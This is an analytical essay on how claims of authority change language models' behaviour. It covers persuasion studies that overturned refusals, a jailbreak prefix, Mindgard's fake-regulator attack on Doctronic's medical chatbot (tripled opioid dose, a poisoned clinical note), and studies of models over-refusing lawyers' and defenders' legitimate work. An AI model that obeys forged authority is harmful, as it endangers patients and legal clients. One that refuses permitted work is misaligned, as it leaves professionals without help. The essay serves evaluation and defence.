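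A tester could separate the effects of familiarity and expertise by varying who is said to have approved the request: a sister who is a chemist, a sister who is a gardener, or a stranger with either job. If credentials matter, citing a chemist should get more help than citing an equally familiar gardener. If only familiarity matters, citing either sister should get the same amount of help.

In Dolan's article, Meincke and his colleague Dan Shapiro also said that models comply more when told that a survey of people favoured the request, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This would fit the human-text explanation, since the two sentences are nearly identical. But it conflicts with their 2025 data. The social-proof prompt in that study was about other language models, and raising the share that had supposedly complied from 8% to 92% increased compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to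 17.5%. Their claim may hold only for newer models.

They also said that newer models comply far less when they detect a persuasion tactic, and compared this to the reaction of people, who do resent manipulation. But if learning from human text can explain both more and less compliance, that explanation predicts very little until someone specifies when to expect each.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave nine models a large request, which they refused, and then a smaller version of it. People are more likely to agree to the smaller request after refusing the larger one. So was Claude Opus 5, which complied 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. The tactic lowered compliance by 15.5 to 23.0 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and the leading models from OpenAI and Google. All of these models were trained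 on huge collections of human writing, so the opposite reactions probably come from differences in later training.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that one copy's text would omit passages where a credential precedes agreement. If that copy deferred less to experts, that would support the explanation. An easier test would be to compare a model before and after the stage of training where human ratings shape its replies.

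Meincke and colleagues also infer that the susceptibility lies beneath a model's explicit reasoning, because it persisted in models that reason before they answer. All three models had reasoning switched on throughout, so the study can't show how much reasoning reduced the susceptibility. Measuring that would require running the same prompts with reasoning switched off.

### A compliant answer may be useless

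In the 2025 study, a judge model marked each reply yes or no for whether it did what the user asked, but did not check whether the chemistry was correct. The paper prints several sets of instructions for the same drug, with different steps. Two include a step that the drug's structure doesn't require.

The requests were also fairly harmless. One concerned a common local anaesthetic, and in the other the user asked to be insulted. Some developers would consider refusing either one over-refusal. The experiment shows that an expert's name can overturn a refusal, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous that is. For the 2026 study, the researchers chose six substances from US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, which makes refusal much easier to defend.

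They also distinguished partial from full compliance. A reply that named ingredients but left out important quantities or temperatures counted as partial, and one that supplied those details counted as full. According to Dolan, the headline rates include both. An increase from 25% to 35% therefore doesn't show whether the expert's name produced more complete answers, which matter most. Those could have stayed at 10 in 100 or doubled to 20.

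People checked the judge's grades on 70 conversations, an average of fewer than two for each of the study's 42 combinations of model, principle and prompt version. The check supports the judge's general accuracy but can't show that it graded the scientist's conversations as accurately as the stranger's.

Models seem to treat requests for instructions and requests for explanations differently. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable instructions and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models no longer refused in 263 cases. A grader that counts any informative reply as compliance would record many of those explanations as safety failures, although they may be what the developer wants.

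To measure how useful the replies are, testers could ask chemists to mark the errors and missing steps in each one, without telling them which prompt produced it. The chemists could then compare the replies with what the same user would find through an ordinary web search. A reply that is wrong, or that only repeats the first page of search results, adds little to what a malicious user can already do. Neither step would require anyone to make the chemicals.

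### Small models as stand-ins for stronger ones

In a pilot, Meincke and colleagues ran their 2025 prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini. They paired seven requests with seven persuasion principles, making 49 combinations. GPT-4o always complied in 12 of these, even without persuasion, and never complied in 10, even with it. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Counting the 22 excluded combinations as no change would reduce the average increase from about 10 percentage points to about 6.

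In the pilot's regression results for the 27 combinations, persuasion added about 15 points for insults but less than 2 for drugs. These figures cover all seven principles, so the effect of authority alone might be larger or smaller. They still make it unlikely that the large model would show the small model's 90-point result.

The three models in the 2026 study are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. Jordan's results for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 moved in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to use a company's small model to predict how its large one will behave. Larger models are also not always safer. In *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts*, a benchmark of illicit requests, the small Llama 3.1 8B avoided helping in 84.9% of cases set under US law, compared with 66.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59.2% for DeepSeek-V3,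 which has 671 billion parameters.

Compliance also varies by developer. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for extreme and harmful positions. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly everything without any persuasion. An authority claim could hardly have raised Gemini's compliance, so a tester who looked only at the increase might have called it the most resistant model.

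The choice of requests affected the 2026 study in a similar way. The researchers first tested every candidate substance, then chose from those that models neither always refused nor always explained. This is sensible for detecting an effect, because compliance can't rise from 100% and may be stuck at 0%. But the 10-point increase therefore applies to borderline requests, and doesn't show whether a scientist's name would help with requests the model always refuses, such as the most dangerous ones.

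The prompts were also selected. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that obvious tactics had stopped working on newer models, so they hid time pressure in a long list of dull technical details. They may have moved the expert into a fictional scene for the same reason. Meincke argues that people may not need computer security skills to misuse these models. That seems right for GPT-4o mini, but some of the 2026 prompts took more skill to write than most users would bring to a chat.

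### The rest of the product

Both studies tested models without the other parts of a deployed system, and even a short instruction from the operator can change a model's behaviour. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes a test in which people told models to misreport die rolls on their behalf. Llama 3.3 followed requests for outright cheating 79% of the time, and three other models did so 98% of the time. Compliance fell when the researchers added a warning against dishonesty, either to the model's standing instructions or to the end of the user's message. Nobody claimed authority in this test, so a warning might work less well when the user claims to be an expert.

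A filter that checks only the model's reply has an advantage here because its input doesn't include the expert's name. If it blocked 90% of compliant replies, whatever prompt produced them, the 2026 authority rates of 25% and 35% would fall to 2.5% and 3.5%, and the expert's name would add one percentage point instead of ten.

Users can also retry a refused request. If a request succeeds 25% of the time, trying it in five fresh conversations gives a 76% chance of at least one compliant reply. At 35%, the chance is 88%. The expert's name makes little difference for a user that persistent, and limiting repeated attempts would probably prevent more harm than training the model to ignore famous scientists.

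## Lawyers and courts whose requests are refused more often

Stating a profession can also make a model less willing to help. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found that models refused more often when a prompt claimed that the user was a lawyer or worked for a court. Lawyers' ordinary work involves violence, sexual offences and other subjects that developers train models to treat with caution. Guides to using chatbots often advise people to state their role first, so a defence lawyer may be refused because she followed that advice.

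The researchers tested four small open-weight models, each with about 8 billion parameters or fewer: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen 3 8B and the Swiss model Apertus 8B. All four can run on a single graphics card in the user's own building. This is useful to courts because case files are confidential, and a commercial chatbot sends whatever the user types to another company's servers. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has been moving towards internal AI tools since 2021. Running the models locally also made refusals easier to interpret, since a commercial service may add its own filters, and a tester can't always tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model.

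### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The prompts came from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to measure over-refusal. In one typical prompt, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. The researchers had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrite each one as five harmless requests that still looked risky. Three other models voted on which of the rewritten requests were safe, leaving 80,000 prompts. The researchers estimate that up to about 1.8% of these may be harmful.

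Kucherenko and colleagues took 200 prompts from each of five categories: violence, sexual, harmful, illegal and unethical. They ran each prompt alone, with a prefix in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, and with a prefix in which the user claimed to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. They adapted the court prefix from prompts that staff at a real supreme court use. A fourth version used a common kind of jailbreak that told the model its restrictions no longer applied. The table shows the models' refusal rates in English.

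| Model | No prefix | Defence lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Llama, Gemma and Apertus refused more often when a prefix attributed the request to a defence lawyer or the supreme court. The researchers suggest that the effect grows with the institution's standing, but Apertus refused the lawyer more often than the court.

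They also describe the overall rise as 2- to 20-fold, but the table shows rises of only 1.4- to 2.6-fold for Llama, Gemma and Apertus. The larger multiples come from cases where the model refused almost nothing to begin with. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the study, reported that the supreme-court prefix raised Llama's refusals of English prompts in the sexual category from 1 to 15 out of 200, a 15-fold rise but only 7 percentage points. With the prompts translated into German, Llama's refusals rose from 16.5% to 53.3%. That is only about a threefold rise, but at 37 percentage points it would mean far more refused requests for a lawyer.

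Qwen 3 was the exception. It refused about 2% of the prompts at baseline, and some of those refusals may have been correct responses to harmful prompts. According to the study's main text, Qwen 3's changes were too small to be significant, but the statistical appendix marks the rise with the lawyer prefix as significant. Qwen 3 may also refuse in ways that are harder to detect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how 16 models decline requests, found that 22% to 34% of refusals by Qwen models were implicit, compared with 10% or less for most others. But even if the graders missed a third of Qwen 3's refusals, its true baseline would be only about 3%.

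How the researchers detected refusals seems to have made little difference to the other models' refusal rates. In the first version of the study, they looked only for typical refusal phrases, and in the second they also used a judge model. Llama's refusal rate in French with the supreme-court prefix was 46.1% by the first method and 46.9% by the second.

### The missing gardener

The experiment had no control with an irrelevant identity, such as the gardener in a matched test, so it can't show how much of the rise came from legal authority. The jailbreak can't serve as that control because its wording was meant to change the model's behaviour.

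Other research suggests that an identity can raise refusals even when it carries no authority. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to answer as a person of a certain race, religion, gender or disability, then asked them to rate how offensive some texts were. Llama 3 8B refused about 14 percentage points more often with an identity than without one, and Gemma 2 9B about 13 points more. These identities described the model, not the user, so the results are only a rough guide to what a gardener prefix would do. The effect mostly faded in more capable models, which may mean that a court able to run a larger model would get fewer of these refusals.

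Kucherenko and colleagues reworded their prefixes and retested them on the English sexual prompts. Llama's refusal counts hardly changed, but Apertus refused the reworded supreme-court version 55 times out of 200, compared with 29 for the original. They conclude that the claim of authority causes the effect, whatever its wording. The retest does make it unlikely that the effect came from one particular phrasing. But every version contained a legal claim, and the original prefixes also mentioned a client or an official case, so a user who says she is a novelist researching a criminal case might get just as many refusals.

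The researchers also put the prefixes in the user's message, and they state in the first version of the study that they gave the models no standing instructions. A court would more likely put its name and purpose in standing instructions, written once for all its staff. These results don't show whether that would lead to fewer refusals or more.

### Paragraphs from Swiss judgments

The researchers then tested the models on real legal texts, using 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They split the sections that state the facts into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information from each one in English, French and German, with and without the supreme-court prefix. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5% of the paragraphs in any language, and Gemma's rate fell slightly with the prefix. The other two models refused far more. The table compares their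 results with those on the benign prompts.

| Model and text | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, benign prompts | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1, Swiss judgments | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus, benign prompts | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Apertus, Swiss judgments | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |

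A judgment had about eight paragraphs of facts on average. At a refusal rate of 69%, Llama would process only two or three of them.

Kucherenko and colleagues write that the prefix had a much weaker effect in German than in French. This is true of Apertus with both kinds of text, but Llama's rise in German was its largest on the benign prompts and its smallest on the judgments. Llama's results therefore don't support a general rule about languages. A court that works in several languages would have to test its own model on its own kind of document in each language.

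With the supreme-court prefix, Gemma refused more than a fifth of the benchmark's benign English prompts but almost none of the judgments. A court that relied on the benchmark alone might reject a model that would have handled its files. However, the judgments are published texts, and the researchers say they lacked access to restricted case files, which could contain more graphic material.

### Students who said they were defenders

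*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in computer security. It analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate, but three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) together refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

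The two groups in this comparison contained different requests, and students may have explained themselves mainly when a request looked suspicious. The published rates also imply that only about one prompt in twenty mentioned authorization. Campbell and colleagues give a rate of 50.0% for prompts that combined authorization with attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", but the same arithmetic suggests that this rate is based on about ten prompts. They identified authorization by keywords, some of which, such as "competition" or "our network", don't necessarily claim permission.

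To get closer to a matched test, they had a model rewrite the refused prompts without the authorization language. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of only about ten prompts. If they reran only the refused prompts, as their description suggests, the rate could fall but not rise, so part of the drop may be chance.

The refusal counts are rough too. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for typical phrases. In a check of 200 replies, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while people labelled 35%. The study is decent evidence that authorization didn't reduce refusals by these models, but weaker evidence that it increased them. Kucherenko's tests are stronger evidence of an increase because they compared identical prompts with and without the claim.

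### Why a claim might raise suspicion

All the explanations offered so far for why a professional claim makes a model refuse are conjecture. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that the request is sensitive, since people don't usually give their credentials when asking for something like a recipe. They also suggest that the models may have learned during safety training that attackers often pose as professionals. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that benign prompts about crime are already close to the point where a model refuses and that the prefix pushes them past it, but this describes the effect more than it explains it.

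In Llama, an obvious jailbreak caused more refusals than a polite claim to be a lawyer, but in Gemma and Apertus it caused fewer. One might expect the jailbreak to cause more if the models had learned to recognise impostors' tricks. The Gemma and Apertus results don't refute that explanation, because a jailbreak can also succeed, and each success lowers the refusal count.

Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical representation of the whole prompt (0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but barely better than chance from the presence of attack vocabulary and authorization phrases (0.57). So the models were probably reacting to the overall meaning of a prompt rather than to those words and phrases. A claim of authority could therefore make refusal more likely by making the whole message resemble requests that developers trained the model to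 refuse.

The higher refusal rate may have nothing to do with suspicion. A model told that it is helping with an official court case might decline because it has learned not to give legal advice. Testers could easily check this by sorting the refusals by the reason given.

Some distrust of such a claim makes sense on a public chatbot, where anyone can make it, but on a court's internal computer, where only staff can log in, that distrust just obstructs them. In that setting, the simplest remedy is to leave out the claim, since the login has already established who the user is. Without the claim, Llama would still have refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs, down from 69.0%.

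### When a defence team can't use its own file

Suppose a public defender represents someone accused of a sexual assault and asks the office's local model to summarise the witness statements. The model refuses most of them, so she has to read and summarise them herself, and has less time to prepare for the hearing. A colleague who handles fraud cases doesn't get these refusals. The quality of a person's defence then depends partly on the type of charge. It could also depend on language, since Apertus refused 19.3% of the French paragraphs with the supreme-court prefix and only 2.5% of the German ones. There seems to be no documented case of this in a real office, so the harm is an inference from test results.

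A summary that leaves out the violent parts of a statement without saying so is worse than an open refusal, because the lawyer may not notice that work remains to be done. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse less, human graders were told to count a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user had asked for. Testers of legal assistants should also count such replies as refusals. Kucherenko and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant answers are difficult to detect.

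### When a system believes a false authority

A legal assistant can also do harm by accepting a precedent, order or official that it should have rejected. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that in a lawsuit the opponent writes part of what the assistant reads. Much of the damage is permanent. For example, a forged order to disclose documents might lead the assistant to release privileged letters, and the other side can't forget what it has read. A message from a supposed court clerk postponing a deadline might lead it to change the calendar, and a missed deadline can end a claim. Someone posing as a police officer might obtain a witness's address.

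False precedents are already common. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In most such matters, a model invents the precedent and a person fails to check it, so nobody deceived the model. But once a fake case appears in a court filing, it can mislead the next AI system that reads the filing.

A made-up case can even gain real institutional backing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited a decision called *Varghese* that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge attached the fake text to the court's opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both initially added the full text. For a while, a model that looked up *Varghese* could have found it in a trusted source.

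### Altered laws and missing product tests

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models respond to false legal texts. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. Models answered with no documents, with the genuine laws, and with versions in which another model had subtly changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relation between two provisions. The instructions allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading. GPT-OSS 120B got 62.6% right without documents, 92.5% with the genuine laws and 13.4% with the altered ones, well below the 25% expected from guessing. With the altered laws, it therefore got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without documents.

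A lawyer who received a skilfully altered statute would probably also get the answer wrong unless she checked an official copy, which the models could not do. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, but the simpler explanation is that they are better at reading the text they are given. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of the seven models with altered laws, at 31.8%, but lowest with genuine ones, at 68.0%. Law also does not seem to be uniquely vulnerable, although the study suggests it is, because four of the seven models scored even lower on medical questions with altered texts than on the legal ones.

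These tests covered models alone, but a legal product may also check citations against a database. Few studies have tested products with false claims of authority, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a commercial legal assistant with a forged court order or a user posing as an official.

The closest evaluation is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products on more than 200 questions. The tests took place in 2024, so the results describe older versions. Some of the questions contained a mistaken premise, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. In one example, Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false belief that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage in the United States, then added further errors. But the user in that example was mistaken rather than posing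 as someone else, and did not attribute the belief to any authority.

More recent evaluations mostly don't test false claims of authority. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports that legal AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy in one comparison and human lawyers 71%. High accuracy on honest questions is weak evidence of how a tool would handle a forged source. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients whose beliefs often conflicted with court records. The models sometimes turned a client's unsupported legal theory into a professional-looking memo. The researchers again tested models rather than products, and the clients claimed no authority. Testers could add a false claim of authority by having the client say that a judge had already approved the theory.

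### Genuine requests beside false ones

A test with forged court orders also needs genuine ones, or an assistant that rejects every order will score well. The results below for three legal assistants are invented.

| Assistant | Forged orders rejected (of 100) | Genuine orders accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 |
| Checks the court's register | 95 | 90 |

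One simple way to combine the two columns is

*J* = share of forged orders rejected + share of genuine orders accepted − 1

The first two assistants score 0 because neither distinguishes forged orders from genuine ones. The third scores 0.85. A law firm should still look at both columns, since obeying a forged order may do far more harm than querying a genuine one.

The genuine and forged orders must differ in a way the assistant can check, such as whether the case number exists in the court's register. Testers should also run each order with and without an added authority claim.

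Cui and colleagues added 600 harmful prompts to their benchmark for the same reason. Among the 32 models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89). Many models that looked safe may simply have refused more of everything. As OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model's refusal rate on the hardest harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the later version refused only about 62% of the harmful ones.

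The studies of claims as permission have mostly tested either requests that models should refuse, as Meincke's team did, or legitimate ones, as Kucherenko's and Campbell's teams did. Qwen 3's near-zero refusal rate may therefore reflect good judgement, or it may mean that the model would help almost anyone with almost anything. A court that chose it based on Kucherenko's results would still need to check whether it refuses the requests it should.

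In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted false citations and quotations in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were false. Claude Opus 4.8, working in a different agent system, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 would look better to a tester who counted only the errors found, but a clerk who had to check every flag might prefer Claude. False citations are rarer in most real briefs than in the test, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong in practice.

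Many false alarms came from genuine cases that were missing from CourtListener, the free database the agents searched. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of such citations as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. People who represent themselves in court often can't afford the commercial databases they would need to prove a citation is genuine, so a court that relied on such a checker could doubt their real precedents most often.

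## Fabricated regulators and a prescription chatbot in Utah

Most tests of false authority use a model on its own, but in January 2026 the London security firm Mindgard tested a product already in public use, the medical chatbot of the New York start-up Doctronic. The chatbot accepted notices from regulators that do not exist, then gave unsafe advice. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, it spread vaccine conspiracy theories, tripled a dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment.

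Doctronic had just begun renewing real prescriptions in Utah, so the result drew a lot of attention. But Mindgard had tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the system that renewed prescriptions. The result's implications for patients depend mostly on how different the two systems are.

### How the renewal pilot works

Doctronic's public chatbot answers medical questions for free, and users can pay $39 for a video visit with a physician. In Utah, the company also wanted its AI to renew prescriptions for people who already take a drug for a chronic condition. State law lets only licensed professionals do this, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI products, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

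The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Although the title calls it a draft, both sides had signed it in October 2025. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract. Injured patients can still sue. According to *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026), the pilot began in December, and the state announced it on 6 January.

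A patient first proves her identity through an outside service, then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. Then it either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it may not start a new drug or change a treatment.

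Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company's founders described a faster handover to Nolan, in which physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10%, without the stage of reviewing every renewal afterwards.

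### What the company and the state replied

Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, he described the Utah version as "structurally different". It can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases, and sends anything unusual to a physician. He added that a chatbot's words don't authorise a prescription, and that Mindgard's false notices had not changed the system for other users. He told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note".

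The state mostly agreed. On its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". It concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that "hard stops" prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The first conclusion hardly addresses Mindgard's result, because typical users don't invent regulators. The office did not explain there how it had reviewed the safeguards or whether anyone had tested the pilot system with fake notices.

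The replies are plausible. Someone could persuade a language model to write that it will triple a dose without changing the order, if ordinary software sends the order and copies the dose from the pharmacy record. If the pilot works as Pavelle described, the OxyContin result could not happen there, both because the drug isn't on the list and because the dose can't change.

But these are descriptions of a design, and neither the company nor the state seems to have published a test of it. Pavelle said the pilot system would reject prompts like Mindgard's. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his firm couldn't prove or disprove that another version of the chatbot existed. An outsider would have trouble finding out, since the renewal service requires a verified identity and a valid prescription. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion piece, called the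 difference between the systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems right.

Mindgard's evidence has weaknesses too. The firm sells security testing for AI, so it benefits from alarming results. Press reports describe the attempts that worked but don't give the number that failed. They also don't mention a control, such as a test with the same false dose but no regulator's name, so the chatbot might have accepted any confident statement about medicine.

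### A false statement in the doctor's notes

The testers also worried about what the chatbot might pass on to a physician. SC Media reports that most of the manipulations lasted only one session, but that the researchers also got a tripled OxyContin dose into a clinical note, which could go to a physician for approval. Pavelle's point about a single session doesn't fully address this concern, because a note remains after the session ends.

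Most physicians would probably notice a tripled opioid dose, and Doctronic says it would not supply the drug anyway. A smaller error about an ordinary drug would be harder to spot, and the note might not show where the error came from, as in the earlier reflux example. In the research on false reliance described earlier, physicians gave up correct answers when an AI assistant was wrong but seemed to have good evidence. Nobody appears to have tested whether Doctronic's physicians would approve an altered note.

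Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription Doctronic issues nationwide. This review is a real safeguard, but a misleading note would weaken it because the physician relies partly on the note to decide.

### From a sentence to a pill

Suppose a patient in the pilot takes amlodipine, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list. She sees a fake notice online saying that a regulator has doubled the standard dose, believes it, and pastes it into the conversation. The table lists what would have to go wrong for the pharmacy to give her the higher dose.

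| Step | Safeguard in the pilot | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| She enters the notice | Identity check | It limits who can use the system, not what they write |
| The model believes the notice | The model's own caution, and a second AI that monitors conversations | The public chatbot failed Mindgard's test. Doctronic asserts that the pilot system would pass |
| The model tries to order the higher dose | The order must match a listed drug and an existing prescription | The agreement requires this, but there is no published test |
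| A physician sees the order | Approval of every renewal during the first phase | Published results cover ordinary requests, not false notices |
| A pharmacist fills the order | A label showing that an AI issued it, and the right to query it | The agreement requires this, but there are no published results |

The comparison with her existing prescription is the strongest of these safeguards, because it works even if the model treats the notice as genuine. If the comparison works as described, her renewal goes out at the old dose regardless of the remaining steps.

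The patient could still be harmed if the chatbot tells her that the recommended dose has doubled and she takes two tablets instead of one. Pavelle is right that a chatbot's words can't change a prescription, but a patient can act on those words without a new prescription. The risk is greater with the public chatbot, because people ask it for medical advice and no physician has to approve its answers.

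A fake notice could also affect whether the system renews a drug at all. Suppose a patient has been having dizzy spells, and the notice claims that people on amlodipine no longer need to report them to a doctor. The drug is on the list and the dose hasn't changed, so the order passes both checks. The model should send the patient to a physician, but if it follows the notice, it may renew the prescription instead. A false notice presumably can't alter the commercial database Doctronic uses to check for dangerous drug combinations, but there is no equivalent database of a patient's symptoms.

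During the first phase, a physician still has to approve that renewal. Later, most renewals would go out without anyone looking. If a false notice led to five wrong renewals and physicians reviewed a random 5% of all renewals, the chance that they would see at least one of the five is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With a 10% sample it is about 41%. Either way, they would see it only after the patient could have collected the drug.

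### What the first five months measured

The state's figures for ordinary requests are fairly encouraging. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests (0.72 × 0.09), the AI would have renewed a drug when the first physician wanted more information. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

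According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This method favors the AI because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The sample was also small, and the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

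As with the legal research tools, good results on ordinary requests are weak evidence of resistance to false claims of authority.

The state or the company could fill this gap without risk to anyone. Testers would need a copy of the pilot system with fictional patients and no connection to pharmacies. They would run matched tests with false notices and record whether each notice changed the order, the decision to involve a physician, the advice to the patient or the clinical note. They could then give the notes to physicians who didn't know which ones were altered and count how many errors the physicians caught. The results would show which of the safeguards in the table work.

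### Reporting the flaw

Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January 2026, according to Axios, and on 25 January received an automated message that the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard told the company that the flaws remained and that it planned to go public. Doctronic closed the ticket again on 29 January. Mindgard then shared its report with Axios and said that the flaws persisted.

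This is Mindgard's account. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic takes security research seriously, welcomes responsible disclosure, and runs its own adversarial tests. Both accounts could be true if a customer support system treated the report as a routine complaint and nobody with the right expertise read it. A company whose product gives medical advice should have a separate contact for security reports, where someone must reproduce the problem before anyone closes the ticket.

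The agreement with Utah doesn't clearly cover this situation either. Doctronic has to tell the state about user complaints and any harm to patients from a renewal, and answer requests for other relevant information. But the reporting terms don't specifically mention security flaws that outsiders find, and a flaw in the public chatbot could easily fall outside them. The state office told MedCity News that it had known about this type of risk before the pilot began.

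### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. Board members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They did not mention Mindgard's test. They objected that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions, and that patients who skip this can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. That reassessment is also the part of the process a fake notice could distort most easily, because the fixed checks on drug and dose don't cover it.

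The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory. They mainly argued that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also said that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

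This is a reasonable argument for not suspending the first phase, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to begin the later ones, when physicians would stop approving renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians objected to any plan to let an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned in May that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The board later ratified its letter unanimously and has since formed a joint working group with the state's AI office.

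### The May memorandum

On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether Doctronic must obtain patients' full health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney function, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. The office considered requiring either the records or a free video visit with a clinician before any renewal, but recommended a weaker rule that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they decline.

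The memorandum doesn't discuss Mindgard's test, but its recommendation is relevant to the same problem. A system with access to a patient's records can check her statements against them, so it depends less on what she types. Under the weaker rule, statements from patients who decline remain the hardest to check.

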